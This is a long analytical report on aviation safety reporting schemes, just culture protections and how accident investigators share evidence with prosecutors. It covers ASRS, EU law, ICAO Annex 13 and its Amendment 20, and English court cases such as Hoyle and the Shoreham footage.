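The waiver gives less protection than the word "immunity" suggests. The finding of a violation can still stand, and a finding within the past five years disqualifies a person from the waiver, so a pilot who has used it once cannot rely on it again for five years. The circular mentions fines and suspensions but not revocation, the outright loss of a licence. It does not restrict employers or people who sue. Controllers covered by a separate FAA programme do not get the waiver.

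The waiver is also easier to change than the ban on using reports, because it is a policy in a circular that states that it does not have the force of law. In the scheme's early years, the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, complained that the waiver amounted to "blanket immunity" and proposed to change it, because the agency believed it could not enforce its rules properly. The aviation community objected immediately, and Bond modified the proposal.

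People who report an accident or a crime to ASRS lose even their confidentiality. NASA passes accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, with the reporter's name on them. NASA warns people not to send it such reports.

### What reporters hear back

Because NASA returns the strips, it cannot write to reporters later to tell them what their reports achieved. Instead, it publishes a searchable public database and a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, which prints extracts from reports and gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. The briefing also gives examples of alerts that led to action. After a 2023 alert about markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway.

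The European regulation can require more direct feedback because the employer usually receives the report. Employers must regularly tell their staff about the analysis of occurrences that led to preventive or corrective action. This is because, according to the regulation's preamble, feedback encourages people to report.

### What European law protects

Article 16 of the regulation protects the person who files a report and anyone mentioned in it. Employers may not treat them worse because of what the reporter wrote. Nobody may use information from a report against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Governments may not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent breaches of the law that they know about only from a report.

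People lose these protections if they commit wilful misconduct. They also lose them if they show a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility, and this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. This second exception is roughly what lawyers call gross negligence. According to the preamble, people mentioned in a report should also lose protection if they had a duty to report the event themselves and intentionally failed to do so.

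The limit on government proceedings does not override national criminal law, and injured people can still sue. The limit would probably not have stopped the Schiphol prosecution, because the charges were criminal and the captain had gone to the aviation police, so a safety report was not the authorities' only source of information about the event. Member states may pass stronger protections.

European law goes further than ASRS in restraining employers, whom staff may fear more than prosecutors. Each employer must write internal just culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and each state must name a body to which employees can complain. But the Commission found that 11 member states had failed to name such a body, and it opened infringement cases. At an industry workshop, only 4 of 31 participants knew whether their country had one.

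The regulation replaced Directive 2003/42/EC, which had required every member state to set up mandatory reporting and share the information. The Directive did not require voluntary systems or specify how to analyse the reports, and states interpreted its scope differently. In its account of the Directive's faults, the Commission also mentioned that people feared repercussions for reporting. Some legal protection existed before 2014. *Protection of the source of information* (2008), an article of an earlier EU regulation, required states to refrain from proceedings over unintentional breaches that came to light only through reports, except in cases of gross negligence.

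The EU's central database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015, when the new regulation began to apply, and 291,458 in 2019. The rise was larger than expected from earlier trends and the growth in air traffic, so the regulation probably increased reporting. But it introduced wider duties, common standards and new protections together, and many national databases do not separate mandatory reports from voluntary ones, so the rise cannot show how much the protections contributed. The Commission reached no firm conclusion on whether the regulation had reduced accidents.

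### A model of the decision to report

A simple model shows how these choices work together. Suppose that a pilot has made a mistake and is deciding whether to report it. Let:

- S be the size of the sanction
- p be the chance that someone will discover the mistake without a report
- q be the chance that reporting will bring the sanction
- c be the effort of reporting
- b be the benefit that the pilot sees in reporting, such as the removal of a hazard

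Reporting has an expected cost of qS + c. Silence has an expected cost of pS, and the pilot also gives up b. The pilot therefore reports if

qS + c < pS + b.

The values below are invented for illustration, with S = 100, c = 1 and b = 2 throughout.

| Situation | p | q | Reporting: qS + c | Silence: pS + b | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to discover, weak protection | 0.05 | 0.10 | 11 | 7 | Stay silent |
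| Hard to discover, strong protection | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2 | 7 | Report |
| Easy to discover, weak protection | 0.90 | 0.10 | 11 | 92 | Report |

In the last case the pilot reports without any promise of immunity, but only assuming a 10% chance of sanction for people who come forward and a 90% chance for those who stay silent. Pilots who report must therefore receive some leniency, or at least believe that they will.

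In flight data monitoring, airlines use software to search aircraft recordings for unusual events. According to the reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, many of these programmes give crews incentives to write to their airline when the software may have flagged their flight.

Rearranging the inequality shows that the pilot will report if q is below p + (b − c)/S. For the mistake that is hard to discover, this limit is 0.06. If nobody else could ever find out, p is zero and the limit falls to 0.01, so events that only one person knows about need the strongest protection.

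The model also shows when a legal duty to report helps. Suppose the law adds a penalty of 100 for concealing a mistake. In the first row of the table, the expected loss from silence rises from 7 to 12, so the pilot reports. If p is zero, the penalty makes no difference.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed self-reporting of pollution, safety violations and crime. In their model, an authority checks people with probability p and imposes a sanction s on anyone it finds to have done harm. If a person confesses, the authority imposes a smaller but certain sanction, r, and does not check them. People confess if r is no more than ps, the sanction they would expect if they kept quiet. If the authority sets r equal to ps, everyone who has done harm confesses. The expected sanction for causing harm is the same as without self-reporting,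 so deterrence does not change, but the authority has fewer people to check.

With a sanction of 100 and a 5% chance of discovery, people who report themselves would face a sanction of 5. Full immunity reduces that to zero, which is too generous in Kaplow and Shavell's model because it weakens deterrence. But in their model confessions are useful only because they save the cost of checking people. A safety agency also wants to know how the event happened, and it may reasonably accept some loss of deterrence to find out. The FAA limits that loss by excluding deliberate violations from its waiver of sanctions. Pilots cannot plan an inadvertent mistake to take advantage of the waiver, though they might conceivably take a little less care.

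The reporting inequality omits shame, which was one of the reasons Houtman's Dutch interviewees gave for not reporting. It also omits loyalty, although a pilot may stay silent to spare a colleague. Both schemes try to deal with loyalty, NASA's by removing everyone's name and the EU's by protecting the people mentioned in a report. People also act on what they believe p and q to be, and many of Houtman's interviewees did not know their legal position. S is a single number, but a pilot may face separate sanctions from an employer, a regulator and a court, and the scheme may remove only one of them.

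### How schemes fail

Some people report mainly to protect themselves, which skews what they report. AOPA says that pilots often file with NASA to get the waiver. In the model, with strong protection (q = 0.01), reporting leaves the pilot better off by 5 if the mistake is hard to discover and by 90 if it is easy. The waiver therefore gives people the strongest incentive to report what the FAA would probably discover anyway. Signs of this would be that reports mostly concern violations visible on radar, arrive just before the ten-day deadline, and contain little explanation because the writers are defending themselves.

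A report can be useful even if the pilot filed it only to avoid a suspension. In a report that NASA published in August 2026, a private pilot described flying half a mile into controlled airspace at Monterey, California, for about a minute. Radar could have shown the intrusion, but the pilot also said that the controllers had not answered at least four radio calls, that reception south of nearby Carmel had been poor for years, and that a transmitter on a ridge there would fix it.

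A scheme can also receive more reports than its staff can use. NASA encourages people to report events however insignificant they seem, which is sensible only if someone sorts the reports. ASRS keeps basic data on every report and studies only some in detail. The contract for processing them costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 for each report NASA expects. Flight Safety Foundation notes that analysts choose reports for the public database subjectively, so the number of reports there on a problem is a poor guide to how often it occurs.

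National authorities told the European Commission that collecting and processing reports left them little time for analysis. The evaluation attributes the small number of corrective actions that states took to this workload and to the regulation's failure to define "analysis" clearly. A rising number of reports with few corrective actions is therefore a warning sign, though some reports may be valuable only as part of a pattern.

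Reporters can also lose interest if nothing seems to change. At a Commission workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to reports after they reached the authorities, and the evaluation found that the lack of feedback reduced people's motivation to report. In the model this lowers b, the benefit a reporter expects. If protection is strong and nobody else could discover the mistake, a pilot loses 2 by reporting, so one who expected a benefit of 3 would report but one who expected a benefit of 1 would not.

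NASA cannot order anyone to act on its alerts. An archived edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* shows that recipients answered only 24% to 36% of alerts each year between 1999 and 2006. Some may have fixed the problem without replying, so the response rate is at best a rough guide to how many acted. In the August 2026 newsletter, a controller described a small aircraft crossing the path of a jet on its approach to Teterboro airport, near New York, and begged someone to review the approach. The controller wrote that controllers "have been screaming about this for years". NASA does not verify the reports it prints, so this is one controller's account.

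A fall in reports may also mean that people have given up reporting, but it is as ambiguous here as it was in the Dutch and Danish figures. Reports to a scheme for American charter operators fell in 2025. The *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* from the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs the scheme, interprets the decline as an encouraging sign that members' safety measures were working, but adds that the foundation will watch for "reporting fatigue". AIN thought lower participation was the more likely explanation, because reports to ASRS remained high.

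## Investigating alongside police and prosecutors

After a fatal crash, safety investigators and police need the same wreckage, recorders and witnesses, often on the same day. If the police lock a failed part away for a trial, investigators may not discover that other aircraft have the same fault. But a defendant may lose the chance to have the part tested if investigators cut it open first.

Countries handle this conflict in three main ways. EU law gives investigators defined rights and requires them to agree on terms with prosecutors in advance. American law gives the safety investigation priority unless the crash looks like an intentional crime. In some other countries, a judge or prosecutor controls the evidence, and investigators depend on that person's cooperation.

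### The first days in the European Union

Suppose an airliner runs off the end of a runway in an EU country, several passengers die, and a prosecutor opens a case that afternoon. The main rules are in *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010*.

Until investigators arrive, nobody may move the wreckage or take samples from it, except for safety reasons, to help the injured, or with permission from the authorities in control of the site. The airline and air traffic control must preserve their documents and recordings. The investigator-in-charge, who leads the safety investigation, has a right to immediate access to the site and the wreckage, even if a criminal inquiry has begun.

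The investigator also keeps custody of the flight recorders and other physical evidence, and must be able to trace where each item has been. The prosecutor may send an official to accompany the recorders to the laboratory, which should help if a defendant later alleges tampering. Some countries let prosecutors seize the evidence instead, but the investigator must still have immediate and unlimited access to it.

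The rules on witnesses are less complete. An investigator can call witnesses, require them to provide information, and request medical tests on the crew. But the regulation does not specify whether investigators or police interview a witness first, or require investigators to give any warning. Police must tell a suspect about the right to remain silent, because the answers may become evidence. The law restricts what others may do with a statement given to a safety investigator. A surviving pilot could face both interviews within a day or two, so it would help if investigators explained at the start how theirs differs from a police interview.

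The investigator needs the judicial authority's agreement before an examination that may alter or destroy evidence. If the authority has not agreed within a reasonable time, and at most two weeks after the request, the investigator may go ahead. A prosecutor can therefore delay a test but not veto it. However, the requirement applies "without prejudice to national law", which leaves some doubt about whether this limit holds in countries whose own law gives prosecutors more power.

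Each member state must also ensure that its investigators have advance arrangements with the courts, the aviation regulator and the rescue services. These must cover access to the site, preservation of evidence, regular briefings, exchange of information, proper use of safety information, and dispute resolution. Officials can negotiate these arrangements more easily before a crash, when neither side has a case to protect.

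### Priority in the United States

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* gives NTSB investigations priority over those of any other federal agency. A federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw also gives the NTSB the first right to the wreckage. Only the NTSB may decide who tests it and who may watch.

If the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, determines that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident, the NTSB must give up its priority to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), though it may continue its own investigation. If a federal law enforcement agency only suspects such an act and notifies the NTSB, the NTSB keeps its priority but must help preserve the evidence. Congress added these provisions in 2000 and told the NTSB and the FBI to revise their 1977 agreement, so the Americans also have an advance arrangement.

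Which agency leads depends on whether the act was intentional. If a mechanic carelessly leaves a bolt loose, the NTSB keeps its priority even if prosecutors regard the carelessness as criminal, but if someone plants a bomb, the FBI takes over. A pilot who deliberately flies below the legal minimum height and then crashes by mistake is harder to classify, because the violation was intentional but the crash was not.

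Other agencies may still investigate an accident and question witnesses directly when the NTSB's investigation has priority. That priority applies only to federal agencies, not to state prosecutors. In 2024, Congress required the NTSB and state agencies to coordinate on road accidents so that each gets timely access to the information it needs, including for criminal enforcement.

### When a judge or prosecutor holds the evidence

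According to Stovold and colleagues, lawyers who write for aviation insurers, the criminal investigation overrides the duties in Annex 13 in some countries, which they do not name. The authorities there may suspend the safety investigation, restrict its access to evidence, or withhold the report until the criminal case ends.

Suppose a faulty brake valve may have caused the runway accident, and investigators can only find out by cutting it open. In an EU country, the laboratory might have to wait two weeks. In the United States, the NTSB could arrange the test itself unless the FBI had taken over. Where a judge controls the evidence, the valve might stay in storage until the judge appoints an expert, or even until the trial ends, while other airliners keep landing with the same type of valve.

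There is a reasonable argument for judicial control of tests that destroy a part, because they can't be repeated and a person accused of killing passengers has more to lose from a botched test than an investigator does. This justifies letting the defence and the court observe the test or have a say in how it is done, but not delaying action to protect other passengers until there is a verdict.

### How Dutch prosecutors work with air traffic control

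The Netherlands is subject to the EU regulation, but the relationship that developed there after the Schiphol prosecution depends more on habit and personal contact than on the regulation. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* describes this relationship. The service has had aviation specialists since 1984 and now has an Aviation Expertise Centre, where a national aviation prosecutor and a small staff spend most of the week on aviation cases. Police officers with pilot's licences assist them.

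After a serious occurrence, LVNL, the air traffic control provider, itself contacts the centre. Prosecutors wait for LVNL's internal investigation and later hear its findings. LVNL also posts occurrences on its website, which its safety manager, Job Brüggen, thinks makes them less interesting to the media. Prosecutors and people from the industry discuss cases together, and Belgium has begun something similar. When prosecutors decide how to proceed, they look more favourably on people who reported openly and tried to learn from the event. Failing to take that responsibility may be a reason to prosecute.

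Astrid Nienhuis, the aviation prosecutor at the time of the Schiphol case, regards the case as the solid start of just culture in the Netherlands. She thinks a criminal response was necessary because LVNL was trying to keep the police and the courts out. Brüggen mainly remembers the anger and how long it took to rebuild trust. Both may be right, since the case could have damaged reporting for several years and also forced two hostile organizations to start talking.

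The arrangement has weaknesses. LVNL is the controllers' employer, not an independent safety investigation authority, so its understanding with prosecutors does not determine who holds the wreckage after a crash. What a controller tells LVNL in confidence may still influence a prosecutor through the internal findings. The arrangement also relies on the restraint of a few officials, whose successors might think differently. The favourable account comes from the prosecution service and LVNL, which both have reason to present their relationship as a success.

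### What makes an investigator independent

Investigators' rights of access are of little use if their superiors can order them not to use those rights. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* explains that an independent authority should run the investigation, to avoid conflicts of interest and outside interference in determining the causes.

Independence starts with legal status. An EU safety investigation authority must be functionally independent of the aviation regulator and of anyone else whose interests or mission could conflict with its own, and it may not take instructions from anyone. The U.S. Code (2011) describes the NTSB as an "independent establishment". According to *Driving Safety*, a paper submitted to ICAO in July 2025 by IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA (the trade bodies for airlines and aerospace manufacturers and the international pilots' federation), some investigators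 elsewhere report to the transport ministry, the justice ministry or the civil aviation authority. A civil aviation authority may have approved the procedure that failed, and a justice ministry may also be responsible for the prosecutors.

The authority's funding matters as much as its status. EU countries must give it a budget sufficient for its work, but the regulation sets no amount. The regulation also sets a low minimum for staff, requiring only one available investigator who could lead the investigation of a major accident. A small authority can ask authorities in other member states for help, which they should provide free of charge as far as possible.

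Investigators also need the power to obtain evidence from people who would rather not give it. An EU investigator can question witnesses and has free access to relevant records held by the airline, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the regulator.

The last requirement is freedom to publish. EU authorities must seek comments on a draft from regulators and, through them, from the manufacturer and the airline, but they do not need anyone's consent to publish. They must publish the final report within 12 months of the accident if possible. If they can't, they must publish an interim statement on each anniversary. The NTSB must put every report online for free. Since 2024, whenever a report takes more than two years, it has also had to explain the delay to two congressional committees and then update them every 90 days.

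Investigators do not have to work alone, and they often need the expertise of the people they are investigating. In the EU, regulators can send advisers who examine the wreckage and suggest questions for witnesses, but the advisers may not take part in reading out the cockpit voice recorder or determining causes. American law lets other federal agencies participate in everything except deciding the probable cause.

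### Amendment 20

Most countries are subject to neither of these laws, but they share Annex 13. The ICAO Council adopted Amendment 20 to the annex on 27 March 2026, and the amendment applies from 23 November 2028. In its announcement, ICAO said that recent accidents involving suspected unlawful interference, its term for acts such as hijacking and sabotage, had raised concerns about whether safety investigations could proceed independently or finish at all. Some states had ended an investigation or transferred it entirely to another organization, and the final report was late or never appeared.

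The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) describes the changes in more detail, as they stood two months before adoption.

| Subject | Change | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to evidence | Investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidential material, without delay | ICAO deletes the word "available" from the existing text |
| Duty to finish | A state must complete the investigation even if an unlawful act caused the accident | An explanatory note |
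| Conflicts of interest | A state with a possible conflict may delegate the investigation to another state or a regional body, or invite ICAO or other states to observe | Guidance in an attachment |
| Reports to ICAO | States must send ICAO final reports on aircraft above 2,250 kg, instead of 5,700 kg | A lower threshold |

Deleting the word "available" may have the most practical effect. The Commission warned that the word could be misread as a limit on what authorities must share with investigators. A police force that had seized a recording might argue that the recording was not "available".

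The other two main changes have limited force because notes and attachments are not part of ICAO's Standards. The duty to finish already follows from the Standards, and the note only makes it clearer. Delegation remains voluntary, so a state whose own forces shot down an airliner over its territory would still be in charge of the investigation unless it chose to hand it over. The guidance also encourages states to give the public verified facts promptly and to communicate with victims' families.

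Stovold and colleagues interpret the amendment more broadly, as reinforcing the principle that no criminal or judicial investigation justifies suspending the safety investigation or withholding the report. They wrote in May 2026, before ICAO had published a consolidated text, and relied on ICAO's explanations and an EU decision. ICAO's announcement mentions unlawful interference but not ordinary criminal cases, such as a prosecution for negligence. *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section*, a set of slides by Thormodsson from the ICAO office responsible for the subject, does not mention ordinary criminal cases either.

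The lawyers may still be right about the law. Annex 13 already requires investigations to be separate from judicial proceedings, and if suspected sabotage does not excuse a state from finishing its investigation, it is hard to see how suspected negligence could. ICAO also plans workshops that will include judicial authorities. But the argument rests on existing rules, and ICAO has not announced a new duty of that kind. The lawyers also call delegation a necessary tool, while ICAO lists it among the measures states "may" take.

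In its *Council Decision* (2026), the Council of the European Union decided in advance that the EU would support the amendment and notify ICAO that it would comply. The Commission thought EU law was unlikely to change, because the 2010 regulation already covers most of the same matters. States that object can still notify a difference, as they can with any Standard.

The amendment will come too late for at least one case of the kind that prompted it. After a stabbing in the cockpit of a flydubai jet bound for Israel on 30 September 2026, Saudi Arabia opened an investigation under Annex 13. States typically publish a preliminary report after about 30 days, but in mid-November it was unclear whether Saudi Arabia would publish even that, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026).

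### How many reports go unpublished

By July 2025, when IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA wrote to ICAO, 57% of 269 accidents from 2018 to 2023 had led to a final report. This is one of several counts in the table by IATA, the airlines' trade association. The others come from IATA (2023), IFALPA's *Joint Position Paper* (2025) and IATA's *Safety Report Executive Summary and Safety Overview 2025*. Each date in the table is when the count was made or published.

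| Date | Accidents covered | Share with a final report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | 214, from 2018 to 2022 | 45% |
| June 2024 | 268, from 2018 to 2023 | 52% |
| July 2025 | 269, from 2018 to 2023 | 57% |
| March 2026 | 203, from 2019 to 2023 | 63% |

The share rose from 52% to 57% for almost the same set of accidents, so some of the missing reports were only late. Lateness is normal, since only 31 of the 96 reports in the first count had appeared within a year of the accident. But by the latest count every accident was at least two years old, and more than a third still had no final report.

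Many states also neglect the interim statements they are supposed to issue while a final report is pending. ICAO's *Status of Accident Investigation Reports* shows that 118 of the same 214 accidents had no final report. Of those 118, 30 had a preliminary report, 5 had an interim statement, and the other 83 were open or ICAO had no information about them. Some of the accidents were too recent for an anniversary statement, but probably not most.

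A Flight Safety Foundation count, which IFALPA also cites, is lower, at 160 of 448 events (36%) from 2018 to 2022. It includes serious incidents as well as accidents, and states may put less effort into reporting on events that ended harmlessly.

It is unclear whether compliance is improving. In March 2026 IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, said it was. In November its safety director, Mark Searle, told Reuters that the figure was "floating around that 50%" with no real progress. Searle may have been rounding or using another period. Even so, the rise in the table is weak evidence of improvement, because the later counts gave states more time to finish.

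### The part played by criminal cases

Nobody seems to have counted how many reports are late or missing because of a criminal case. Stovold and colleagues call criminal and judicial proceedings the most common source of delay, but give no data. IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA mainly blame a shortage of money, staff and expertise, citing ICAO's audits of member states, and do not mention prosecutions. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, told Reuters that the usual explanation is a lack of qualified staff, and that some cases are sensitive because someone may have brought the aircraft down on purpose. IATA suspects that politics plays a part in some cases, according to the Oman Observer's *IATA calls for timely accident reports to boost aviation safety*. ACVFFI, an international federation of victims' families, asked ICAO in *Publication of Final Accident Investigation Reports*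 (2025) to find out why reports go unpublished, which suggests the reasons were not well established.

IATA's figures suggest that criminal cases do not explain most of the missing reports. Reports are missing for 43% of accidents, or about 116, including 12 that killed 242 people, according to IATA. If those 12 are the only fatal ones, nobody died in about 100 of the accidents without a report. Prosecutors sometimes pursue cases in which nobody died, as they did at Schiphol, but they have much less reason to.

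The differences between regions also point towards a lack of capacity. IATA (2026) gives report completion rates of 60% to 81% for every region except Africa, where the rate is 19%. Prosecutors probably don't explain this gap, because they would have to be far more active in Africa than in Europe, where investigators completed 75% of reports.

Criminal cases could still be the main obstacle after the worst crashes. Stovold and colleagues write for insurers, who deal with the costliest and most disputed accidents, so their experience may be accurate for those even if it does not hold for less serious ones, such as a tail scraping the runway. They also describe delays, while the trade bodies are mostly trying to explain why reports never appear. A government may also find it easier to blame a staff shortage than to admit that a prosecutor has the wreckage.

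To tell whether criminal cases delay safety reports, researchers would need to know, for each overdue report, whether a criminal case was open and whether investigators had access to the evidence. The interim statements required by Annex 13 must describe the investigation's progress and any safety issues, but they need not explain the delay. The reasons for delay that the NTSB now has to give Congress are closer to the information needed.

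## Keeping statements and recordings out of court

By the end of an investigation, the investigators hold interview notes, cockpit recordings and their own analysis. Police, lawyers, regulators and journalists may want all of it. Under paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13, a state must not release certain records, or let anyone use them, for any purpose except the investigation. A designated authority can make an exception if it decides that the need for a record outweighs the harm its release is likely to do to this investigation and future ones. This decision is called the balancing test.

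The protection has limits. English, Scottish and Canadian courts have released cockpit recordings, and people who sue a pilot in England can use the published accident report as evidence. Courts are much less likely to release what the pilot told investigators.

### The protected records

The list below follows the 2020 edition of Annex 13, as quoted in the High Court's judgment in *Senior Coroner for West Sussex v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2022). The reasons come from ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (Doc 10053, 2016).

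| Record | ICAO's reason for protecting it |
| --- | --- |
| Cockpit voice and image recordings, and transcripts of them | They record people at work, investigators depend on them, and crews who distrust the protection may talk less freely in flight |
| Statements that investigators take from witnesses | Witnesses may have spoken in the belief that nobody would use their words against them |
| Communications between people operating the aircraft | Fear of later use could inhibit talk that keeps the flight safe |
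| Medical and private information | People need to be able to seek treatment without fear |
| Air traffic control recordings and transcripts | Recordings made inside a control room intrude on privacy much as cockpit recordings do |
| Investigators' analysis and opinions | Using them to assign blame defeats their purpose and may discourage cooperation |
| The draft final report | It may change after other states comment, so it can mislead |

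Cockpit recordings are protected from the moment of the accident, whoever has them. Everything else on the list is protected only while the investigators hold or control it. Police can still ask a doctor for the pilot's medical records, or the air traffic control provider for its tapes. ICAO recommends that investigators keep only copies where possible, so that the originals stay available.

Cockpit recordings have had special treatment since they were introduced. When the United States first required voice recorders in 1964, people who commented on the proposed rule insisted that the recordings be used only for accident investigation. The FAA promised not to use them to fine pilots or take away their licences, but pointed out that it could not bind the courts.

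Raw flight recorder data, such as speed and altitude, is not on the list, although the investigators' analysis of it is. The final report is also unprotected because its purpose is to inform the public. European law goes further than Annex 13 by restricting the use of flight data to safety investigation, airworthiness and maintenance, unless the data is stripped of identifying details or disclosed under secure procedures.

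### How the balancing test works

Appendix 2 to Annex 13 contains the rules for the test, and ICAO's manual turns them into six steps:

1. Identify why someone wants the record, and which public interest that purpose serves.
2. Check whether paragraph 5.12 protects the record.
3. Send the applicant to the original source, if there is one.
4. If the record is for criminal, civil, administrative or disciplinary proceedings, check that they cannot settle a "material fact in question" without it.
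5. Weigh the reasons for release against the likely harm to this investigation and later ones.
6. Write down the reasons for the decision, so that later decisions can follow it.

Each state chooses who decides whether to release a record, and it may choose different bodies for different requests. A court might handle requests from prosecutors, while an administrative body handles requests from newspapers. The investigators could decide whether to give a record to the aviation regulator, provided they are independent of the regulator. A legislature can also weigh the arguments for and against release in advance for a whole category of records and write the result into law. In England and Wales, only the High Court can order release.

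The fourth step is the main obstacle for police and litigants. A material fact in question is one that matters to the outcome and that the two sides dispute. For example, if a prosecution depends on whether a captain heard a warning, the prosecutor may need the recording if the captain denies hearing it, but not if the captain admits it.

Appendix 2 then lists nine factors to weigh. Several can favour release:

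- The person concerned consents.
- Someone needs the record urgently to prevent a serious risk to health or life.
- The record reasonably indicates gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent.
- Safeguards can limit further disclosure.
- Someone can summarize the record or remove the names.

The other factors are the purpose for which the record was made, the applicant's intended use, the harm to anyone's rights or interests, and the sensitivity of the record. The list is not exhaustive, and ICAO gives no formula for combining the factors. It advises that public curiosity generally does not justify release, and warns that releasing a record after promising a witness confidentiality is likely to make other witnesses less forthcoming.

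An authority that releases a record can still limit its disclosure by ordering the recipients to keep it confidential, holding a closed hearing, or providing only a summary. Removing names often achieves little after a well-known accident, because everyone in a small aviation community knows who was flying. States must always keep cockpit audio and images from the public, although investigators may print relevant parts of a transcript in the final report.

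Before 2016, states had less demanding guidance in Attachment E to Annex 13, ICAO's *Legal Guidance for the Protection of Information from Safety Data Collection*. Evidence of gross negligence or wilful misconduct was enough for an exception, and so was an authority's view that the circumstances reasonably indicated such conduct. In Appendix 2, signs of gross negligence are only one of nine factors, and a prosecutor must first show that the record is necessary. Appendix 2 is also part of ICAO's Standards and Recommended Practices, while Attachment E was only advice.

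### Three legal models

Annex 13 binds states, so a witness needs a national law for protection in court. American law mainly protects the investigation's conclusions. Section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. NTSB regulations apply the ban to reports containing the Board's findings, such as the probable cause, but not to its investigators' factual reports. The ban does not cover criminal trials. The NTSB also publishes many witness interviews, so an American pilot can be less sure that an interview will stay private than Annex 13 might suggest.

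Under British aviation law, the High Court applies a balancing test to decide whether to release protected records, but no statute keeps the published report out of a civil suit.

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients, has a statutory "safe space". The Health and Care Act 2022 prohibits HSSIB from disclosing material it holds for an investigation, with limited exceptions, such as a serious and continuing risk to patients. HSSIB's reports are also inadmissible in civil and criminal liability cases, employment tribunals and professional disciplinary proceedings unless the High Court orders otherwise. Hospitals' own medical records remain available as usual.

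| | NTSB (US aviation) | AAIB (UK aviation) | HSSIB (English health care) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published report in a damages suit | Barred, except for factual reports | Admissible | Barred unless the High Court allows it |
| Witness interviews | Often published | Withheld unless the High Court orders release | Withheld unless the High Court orders release or another exception applies |
| Cockpit recordings | A court may order disclosure to a party that needs them for a fair trial | Withheld unless the High Court orders release | Not applicable |

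The High Court may allow disclosure of material from the safe space if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to investigations and patient safety. This test is close to the one in Annex 13, but the Act protects a wider range of material and adds a presumption against using the report.

HSSIB may not remain a separate body. In July 2025 Penny Dash's review of patient safety organizations recommended moving its functions to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates English health services, and the government accepted. Parliament created HSSIB by statute, so the move requires new legislation. Until that takes effect, the 2022 Act still governs the safe space. The Commission can prosecute hospitals, so staff might hesitate to confide in one of its branches. The FAA handed its reporting scheme to NASA in the 1970s to avoid the same problem. A new law could reduce the problem by keeping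 investigators' files closed to the Commission's inspectors.

### Using the published report against a pilot

On 15 May 2011 a vintage Tiger Moth biplane crashed in England, killing a passenger, Orlando Rogers, and seriously injuring the pilot, Scott Hoyle. Rogers's mother and sister sued Hoyle for negligence and wanted to use the AAIB's report. The Court of Appeal's *Scott Hoyle v Julia Mary Rogers and Another* (2014) sets out his three objections:

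- A long-standing rule prevents a civil court from treating another tribunal's findings as evidence.
- The report did not meet the court's requirements for expert evidence.
- Even if the report was admissible, the judge should have used his discretion to exclude it.

The court rejected all three. *Court of Appeal clarifies law on expert evidence* (Sheehan, 2014) explains why. Sheehan was counsel for the Secretary of State for Transport, who had intervened in the appeal. The rule about other tribunals exists because a trial judge must decide the case personally and not rely on the view of someone who is neither the judge nor an expert. AAIB inspectors are experts, so the rule does not exclude their expert opinions. The formal requirements for expert evidence apply only to experts instructed for the case. A judge should read the whole report and disregard any opinion on matters that need no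 expertise.

On discretion, the court considered the report particularly valuable because the AAIB is independent and can obtain data that the parties could not obtain, or could obtain only at great expense. The court also found it hard to justify hiding from a judge a document that anyone else could read. It did not think admitting such reports would significantly reduce cooperation with investigators. It had heard evidence that English litigants already used the reports routinely and that most potential civil claims from air accidents were settled on the basis of them.

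ICAO prefers to keep investigators' analysis, conclusions and recommendations out of such cases. Investigators sometimes rely on hypotheses, and a contributing factor in a safety report may not be a cause in the legal sense. ICAO suggests that states could hold a separate investigation for legal purposes, admit only the factual parts of a report, or exclude the report altogether. Its manual cites the High Court's ruling in *Rogers & Anor v Hoyle* (2013), which the Court of Appeal upheld, as a case in which legislation could have limited the use of the report.

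The American ban keeps investigators from becoming witnesses for one side, but families who sue may have to pay an expert to repeat work the state has already done. Admitting only the factual parts is a reasonable compromise, though even a factual statement that the aircraft was too slow can still suggest that the pilot was at fault.

### The Shoreham film

After the Shoreham crash, police asked the AAIB for the pilot Andrew Hill's statements to its investigators, film from cameras in his cockpit, and various test reports. The High Court's ruling in *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016) was apparently the first on such a request in England and Wales.

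The court refused to release Hill's statements and thought it "almost inconceivable" that it could ever be right to release statements made to the AAIB. It said that disclosure would make people less candid with investigators in future, and would be unfair because the AAIB can compel answers and has no clear practice of warning people first, as police must. The police were free to interview Hill themselves, and apparently had.

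The court released the film, which recorded the flight as it happened. Hill had fitted the cameras voluntarily, apparently intending to use the footage in a broadcast, and the court reasoned that pilots with private or commercial reasons to film themselves would continue to do so. It refused to release the reports of test flights and engineering examinations, for reasons it kept confidential. The police had already dropped their request for the AAIB's speed calculations, which the court noted they could make themselves.

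Under the terms of the release, the police could show the film only to their experts, prosecutors, and Hill or any other defendants and their lawyers, and had to return it after the criminal case. The same restrictions applied to analysis of the film.

These conditions were difficult to enforce. Nobody applied for permission to use the film at Hill's trial, and the mistake was noticed only after the jury had been sworn in. The judge then gave permission, partly retrospectively. The jury watched the film in open court, but the judge refused to give copies to the BBC and the Press Association. The police returned the film but kept copies, and the chief constable later apologized for a serious breach of the order.

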